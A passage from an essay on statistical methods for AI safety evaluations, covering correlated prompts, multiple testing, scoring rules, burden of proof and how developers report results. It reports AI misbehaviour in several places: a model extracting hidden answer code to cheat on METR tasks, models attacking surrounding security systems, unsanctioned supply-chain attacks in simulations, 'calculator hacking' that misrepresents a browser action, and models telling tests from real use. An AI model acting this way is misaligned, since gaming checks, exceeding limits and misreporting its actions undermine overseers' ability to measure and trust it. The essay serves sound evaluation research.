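where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If the 500 conversations come from 20 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 500 conversations are then worth about 147 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.6% to 2.0%. If ρ were 1, the tester would in effect have run 20 conversations, and the bound would be 14%.

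Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the binomial formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from template to template. In this example, this model gives a bound of 1.2%. The two methods give quite different bounds, but under both, the clean run is no longer enough to reject a leak rate of 1%.

Repeating a prompt causes the same problem. Kaur examines a figure from Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts, so the figure supports a claim about prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 averages its main behavioral scores over about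 3,200 simulated investigations, made by running about 1,600 sets of instructions twice each. With m = 2 the design effect is 1 + ρ, so these investigations provide as much information as about 1,600 to 3,200 independent ones.

### Many tests, and tests that stop early

A 5% error level applies to one test. If a developer tests 20 true hypotheses independently at the 5% level, the chance that she rejects at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. So if a model is exactly at its limit for each of 20 kinds of harm, a report covering all 20 will probably contain a false alarm.

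The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the chance of any false rejection is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also reduces each test's power. In the leak test, the threshold rises from 10 leaks to 13, and the chance of catching an assistant with a 3% leak rate falls from 93% to about 74%.

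Repeated testing can also produce a reassuring result. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100 has an 8% chance of passing a 250-prompt test without a failure. If the developer runs 20 such tests, there is an 82% chance that at least one will show no failures, and she may report only that one.

A reader can correct for multiple tests only if they know how many there were. Williams and colleagues used past conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Two of these were that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model (p = 0.6567), and more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts (p = 0.0469). On its own, the second result is significant at the 5% level. But a reader who wants to keep the chance of a false success in either test below 5% has to require 2.5% for each, and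 the second result misses that threshold. If the paper had reported only the second comparison, readers could not have made this correction.

Stopping a test once it gives the result the tester wants is a form of multiple testing. The ten-leak rule wrongly rejects a rate of 1% in 3.1% of tests. Suppose the tester also looks halfway and rejects the hypothesis if she already has 6 leaks in 250. That rule alone has an error level of 4.1%, so each look is valid at the 5% level. But the chance that she rejects a true hypothesis at either look is 5.8%. Each further look raises that chance unless she uses a method designed for repeated looks, such as e-values.

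### Scoring decisions

A change in the scoring rule can change a result much more than chance would. The evaluation organization METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need for them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

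| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The first interval contains neither of the other two estimates. It describes the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen the rule, and it would be just as narrow if the rule were bad.

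None of the three rules is clearly right, because when a model cheats, we can't tell whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer to that question. Leaving such attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. METR also notes that the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result could vary even under a fixed scoring rule.

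### Measuring a different property

A test can also measure something other than the property it is named after. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its designers intended. This includes discriminant validity, which means the test does not measure something else instead. For example, a depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if it mainly picks out people with anxiety.

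*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this requirement into a statistical test. Suppose a university uses an algorithm to predict which applicants will do well, and worries that the algorithm really predicts race. The hypothesis under test is that the algorithm predicts race at least as well as it predicts success. The test first adjusts the predictions to each outcome, so that how common each outcome is does not affect the comparison, and then compares the errors. If the errors for race are clearly larger, the test rejects the hypothesis.

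This test puts the burden of proof in the right place, because its error level limits the chance of approving an invalid algorithm. In Coston's admissions example, the test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive, since a valid algorithm can also fail. A pass rules out only the confusion that someone thought to test for.

Safety tests of language models have the same weakness. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding harm in general, and cites attacks that get past a refusal by putting the request in the past tense or in another language. A benchmark of standard wordings may measure only whether a model refuses those wordings. In AISI's sabotage tests, two of the models often refused to do the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the absence of sabotage is partly due to refusals.

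### A version that nobody uses

Testers usually work with a model before its release, and the product may differ from the version they tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5 without the released model's safety classifiers, which can end a conversation or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic repeated part of its own audit with the classifiers on, several scores got slightly worse, because Opus 4.8 behaves a little worse than Opus 5 by these measures. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, since the older model is less capable of helping with something dangerous. That may well be right, but a test of Opus 5 alone could not support this judgment about the whole system.

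A product also changes after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that rates often varied more within the life of one model than between that model and the next. Users had changed what they asked, and OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions. An upper bound from a test before release applies only to the conditions at the time of the test.

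### Checking the assumptions

A tester can check many of these assumptions, and the method Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts checks two at once. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next response. The prompts therefore come from real use, and the result looks like real use to a model. Copies of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. Across three releases, the predicted rates of misbehavior correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

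One forecast for GPT-5.4 predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast seems to have been too low mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real product closely enough, and more simulated conversations would not have corrected that.

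The method also assumes that future users will resemble past ones, that the grader is right, and that including the conversations OpenAI left out, such as those of business customers, would not change the results. It is likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Another check is a positive control, a model that the tester knows to have the behavior. If the test doesn't catch the control, finding nothing in another model means little. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even if a test catches ten out of ten independent controls, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%. The check also assumes that the control resembles the model under test. An assistant trained to leak does so whether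 or not it is being tested, which makes it much easier to catch than one that leaks only when it isn't being tested.

Checks for test awareness also depend on assumptions. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether records came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test record as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure doesn't change if the question makes a model equally more suspicious of every record. But it assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

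Researchers can read a model's internal activity instead of asking it whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied. Outside testers can't do this with the leading closed models, and a difference in internal activity does not by itself show that the difference affects the model's behavior.

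A check can also go out of date. Souly and colleagues improved the realism of their simulations until, on ordinary coding tasks, the best model they tried could tell a simulation from a real session only 62% of the time. In July 2026, AISI reported through Anthropic that Claude Opus 5 could tell real sessions from synthetic copies with 95% accuracy. Better questions account for some of the increase, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 72% with the same questions.

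## How to state and read an evaluation result

A reader can judge a test's assumptions only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model responds harmfully to fewer than 1% of prompts, tests the model on 520 prompts, and finds no harmful responses. A full statement of this result has eight parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis under test | The failure rate is 1% or more. The developer decided in advance to reject this if at most one prompt got a harmful response. |
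| Population of cases | Direct requests for help with a crime, in English |
| Unit counted | One response to one prompt |
| Trials and failures | 520 trials, 0 failures |
| Bound and confidence level | The failure rate is at most 0.57%, with 95% confidence (one-sided) |
| Power against a named alternative | 90% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
| Elicitation | Single prompts with no attempt to trick the model, no tools, safety filters switched off |
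| Assumptions | The prompts are independent, the grader is right, and the model behaves the same way outside the test |

The population of questions needs particular care because a benchmark score can measure two things. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gets the same 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, because a different 100 questions might have included more or fewer that it can answer. NIST compared 22 models and found that two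 models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The choice of unit matters for the same reason. If the developer samples 20 responses to each of the 520 prompts and finds none harmful, she has 10,400 clean responses. The 95% bound on the average failure rate *for those 520 prompts* falls to 0.03%. But for similar prompts the bound is still 0.57%, because there may be a rare kind of prompt that always gets a harmful response, and she has tried only 520 prompts.

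When people attack a model by hand, one trial is usually the whole campaign. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the response to the last, has completed one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favor by counting these prompts as a hundred independent trials.

### Three common sentences, rewritten

**"No harmful outputs were observed."** This sentence would be just as true after 5 prompts, when the 95% bound is 45%, as after 520. The developer could write instead:

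> The model failed on 0 of 520 prompts. At 95% confidence, this does not exclude failure rates up to 0.57% for prompts like these.

At a rate of 0.57%, the model would fail about 5,700 times in a million such prompts.

**"There was no significant difference between the models."** Suppose the old model failed on 5 of 520 prompts and the new one on 3. The developer could write:

> The old model failed on 5 of 520 prompts and the new one on 3 of 520. At 95% confidence, the new model may fail between a tenth and three times as often as the old one. A test of this size would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time.

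The original sentence suggests that the models are about equally safe, while the rewritten one shows that the test could hardly have detected a difference. Mayo and Cox report that Neyman himself called it "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had not rejected it, if the test had little chance of detecting an important discrepancy.

**"The model cannot do this."** No number of failed attempts proves this. If ten attempts failed, the developer could write:

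> The model failed in 10 of 10 independent attempts, with these tools and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At 95% confidence, this result does not exclude a success rate of up to 26% under the same conditions. We did not test other tools or larger budgets.

The reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts during testing should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

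A red team's high success rate on other models does not by itself make its failure on this one informative. In Kaur's earlier example, the team succeeded in 10% of its campaigns against acceptable models, and a single failed campaign multiplied the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. If the team had instead succeeded in 85% of those campaigns, even five failed campaigns would multiply the odds by only 7.6, because the team would break nearly everything it attacked. A developer who reports how often a team breaks dangerous models should therefore also report how often it breaks acceptable ones.

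### Who has the burden of proof

A developer can test the same 1% limit in two ways. She can start from the hypothesis that the model is safe (a failure rate of at most 1%) and hold it back only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Or she can start from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe (a rate of 1% or more) and release it only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Both tests can have an error level of 5%, but they lead to very different decisions. The table gives the chance that she releases the model under each test.

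| Starting hypothesis | True failure rate | Chance of release with 50 prompts | With 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3% | 81% | 7% |
| Safe | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Unsafe | 3% | 0% | Below 0.001% |
| Unsafe | 0.1% | 0% | 91% |

When a test is weak, the release decision depends largely on which hypothesis the developer starts from. With 50 prompts, a developer who starts from "safe" will probably release a model that fails three times as often as the limit allows. If she starts from "unsafe", she can't release any model, because even a perfect score is too little evidence to reject that hypothesis. A model that fails on exactly 1% of prompts, which is the limit, has a 61% chance of passing all 50.

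The starting hypothesis also affects how much a developer will want to test. If she starts from "safe", every additional prompt could jeopardize her release, so she has a reason to test as little as possible. If she starts from "unsafe", she can't release the model without at least 299 prompts. Starting from "unsafe" seems clearly better for a dangerous behavior. Starting from "safe" is reasonable for a minor fault that she can repair after release, such as badly formatted tables.

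### Meehl on "no difference"

When developers compare two models, they often start from the hypothesis that both fail at exactly the same rate. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, Meehl (1967) argued that in psychology a hypothesis of exactly no difference is practically always false. He and David Lykken were analyzing data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, with 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant association between the variables in 91% of the pairs. With so much data, rejecting "no association" told them almost nothing, because they could have guessed that nearly everything is at least slightly associated with everything else.

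Psychologists usually predict the direction of a difference as well, but a theory can easily get this right by chance. Meehl imagined pairing theories with experiments at random. If there is always some difference, and the experiment is powerful enough to detect it, a worthless theory will still predict the right direction half the time. He compared this to a theory in meteorology that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. More precise measurements make a test harder to pass in physics, where a theory usually predicts a particular value, but easier to pass in psychology, where it usually predicts only a direction.

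Two language models with different weights almost certainly don't fail at exactly the same rate. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.99%. With about 12 million prompts per model, a developer would have an 80% chance of finding the new model "significantly safer", although it fails only one time fewer per 10,000 prompts. A training change unrelated to safety would have about an even chance of producing a result in her favor. She can avoid this problem by naming the smallest improvement that would matter and testing whether the actual improvement is at least that large.

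Meehl admitted that his argument is less convincing for experiments that randomly assign people to groups, though he thought it still applied. He also warned against treating a small p-value for a statistical hypothesis as equally strong evidence for the theory behind it. If a new model fails significantly less often on a benchmark, the developer has good evidence that the failure rates differ, but much weaker evidence that her new safety training is the reason, because the model may have seen the benchmark's prompts during training.

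### How much evidence the costs require

A 5% error level takes no account of how bad each mistake would be. Kaur's decision rule does. The regulator who needed odds of 100 to 1 before allowing a release was one case of it, and it works for any costs and starting odds. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

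odds of danger after the test ≤ 1/L

The odds after the test are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. The developer should therefore release the model only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

The table shows how many clean prompts this takes for several costs and starting odds, if a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

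| Cost ratio | Odds of danger before the test | Required likelihood ratio | Clean prompts if an unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Even | 1/10 | 458 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 1/11 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 100 | Even | 1/100 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 100 | 9 to 1 | 1/900 | 1,351 | 136,038 |
| 1,000 | Even | 1/1,000 | 1,372 | 138,145 |

The required number of prompts depends much more on the failure rate than on how bad a disaster or a delay would be. If a disaster is ten times as bad, the developer needs about 460 more prompts to test for a rate of 1 in 100, but if the failure is ten times as rare, she needs ten times as many prompts. So people who disagree about whether a release would be 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a delay may still want tests of similar size, while people who disagree about which failure rate is dangerous probably won't.

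The table assumes that the test works. If there is a 1% chance that the test would come out clean whatever the model does, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 1/100, as with the faulty leak counter. At a cost ratio of 1,000 and even prior odds, no number of clean prompts in that test would then justify a release.

### What developers write

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Critical is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. A model meets it in either of two ways:

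- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

"Cannot rule out" means that OpenAI did not have enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that Astra is Critical. The phrase alone is weak evidence of danger, because it would also be true of a capability that nobody had tested. OpenAI did have evidence suggesting danger, from preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, but it gave no numbers. It put the burden of proof on showing safety, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

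On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

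These attacks prove that Astra can break into that browser and that operating system. But two examples do not establish that it meets the definition, which requires "many" systems and flaws of every severity. The designation is therefore a judgment based on proven cases, and "believe" is the right word for it. This judgment seems sensible, because waiting for proof about many systems could be dangerous.

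The same document reports that OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra "made no such attempts". The document doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 20, the 95% upper bound on Astra's rate of attempts would be 14%, and if there were 200, it would be 1.5%.

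The missing number hardly matters for the comparison with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that made such attempts 56% of the time would have only a 4% chance of making none in four tests, so four tests with no attempts would be enough to reject the hypothesis that Astra makes them as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number matters a great deal for estimating how often Astra would make such attempts in a million tasks.

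OpenAI rightly cautioned that these figures describe the test conditions, not normal use. In late September, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two results are consistent because the situations were different, but AISI's result counts against treating OpenAI's clean run as evidence that Astra stays within its limits in general.

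Anthropic's findings are mostly judgments. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", which concern known chemical and biological weapons. This is a decision to take precautions, which Anthropic can make without proving that the model has these capabilities.

Anthropic also concludes that Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because the model is not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers and does not speed up research dramatically enough. The summary gives no error level or decision rule, so this conclusion cannot be read as a statistical rejection of the hypothesis that the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's assessment that the model's alignment risk is "very low" relies partly on a comparison with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged the risk from Fable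 5 to be very low, and Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. Such an argument can be reasonable, but any mistake in the judgment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

### Disclosures and official guidance

Kaur reviewed nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the reports described how strongly the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the reports date from 2023 to May 2025, so it may not describe current practice. Still, OpenAI's account of Astra's clean run in September 2026 has the same gap.

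NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026, with a section on analyzing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. In its February report, NIST adds that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

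AISI's *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) proposes hierarchical Bayesian models for results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to a few broader groups. According to AISI, the usual analyses often fail on such data, especially when samples are small. AISI has also released a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but an evaluator who uses the tool should report the stopping rule, because the number of trials then depends on the results.

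The most recent official guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to state what they want to measure and why before testing, to check that the test has enough items for adequate power, and to compare automatic grading with human judgments on a representative sample. It mainly covers capability tests and leaves out red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It therefore gives little help to a developer deciding how to report that a model never attempted sabotage.

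Kaur's reporting template is meant for results of this kind. For each type of harm, the developer fills in 22 fields, including the unit, the counts, the number of responses per prompt, the bound, the power and the strongest claim the test supports. For example, if a failure rate of 1 in 100 would be dangerous, a run of 520 prompts with no failures supports the claim that the odds of safety have risen at least tenfold. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 10,000, the same run supports only the upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate.

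Developers already have the data for the template's counts and bound, but not for every field, contrary to Kaur's claim. One field is for how often the testing procedure would break an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. Another is for how far the test prompts are from each kind of real use, including attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks. Developers should leave those fields blank rather than guess, and the blanks would also be useful to readers.
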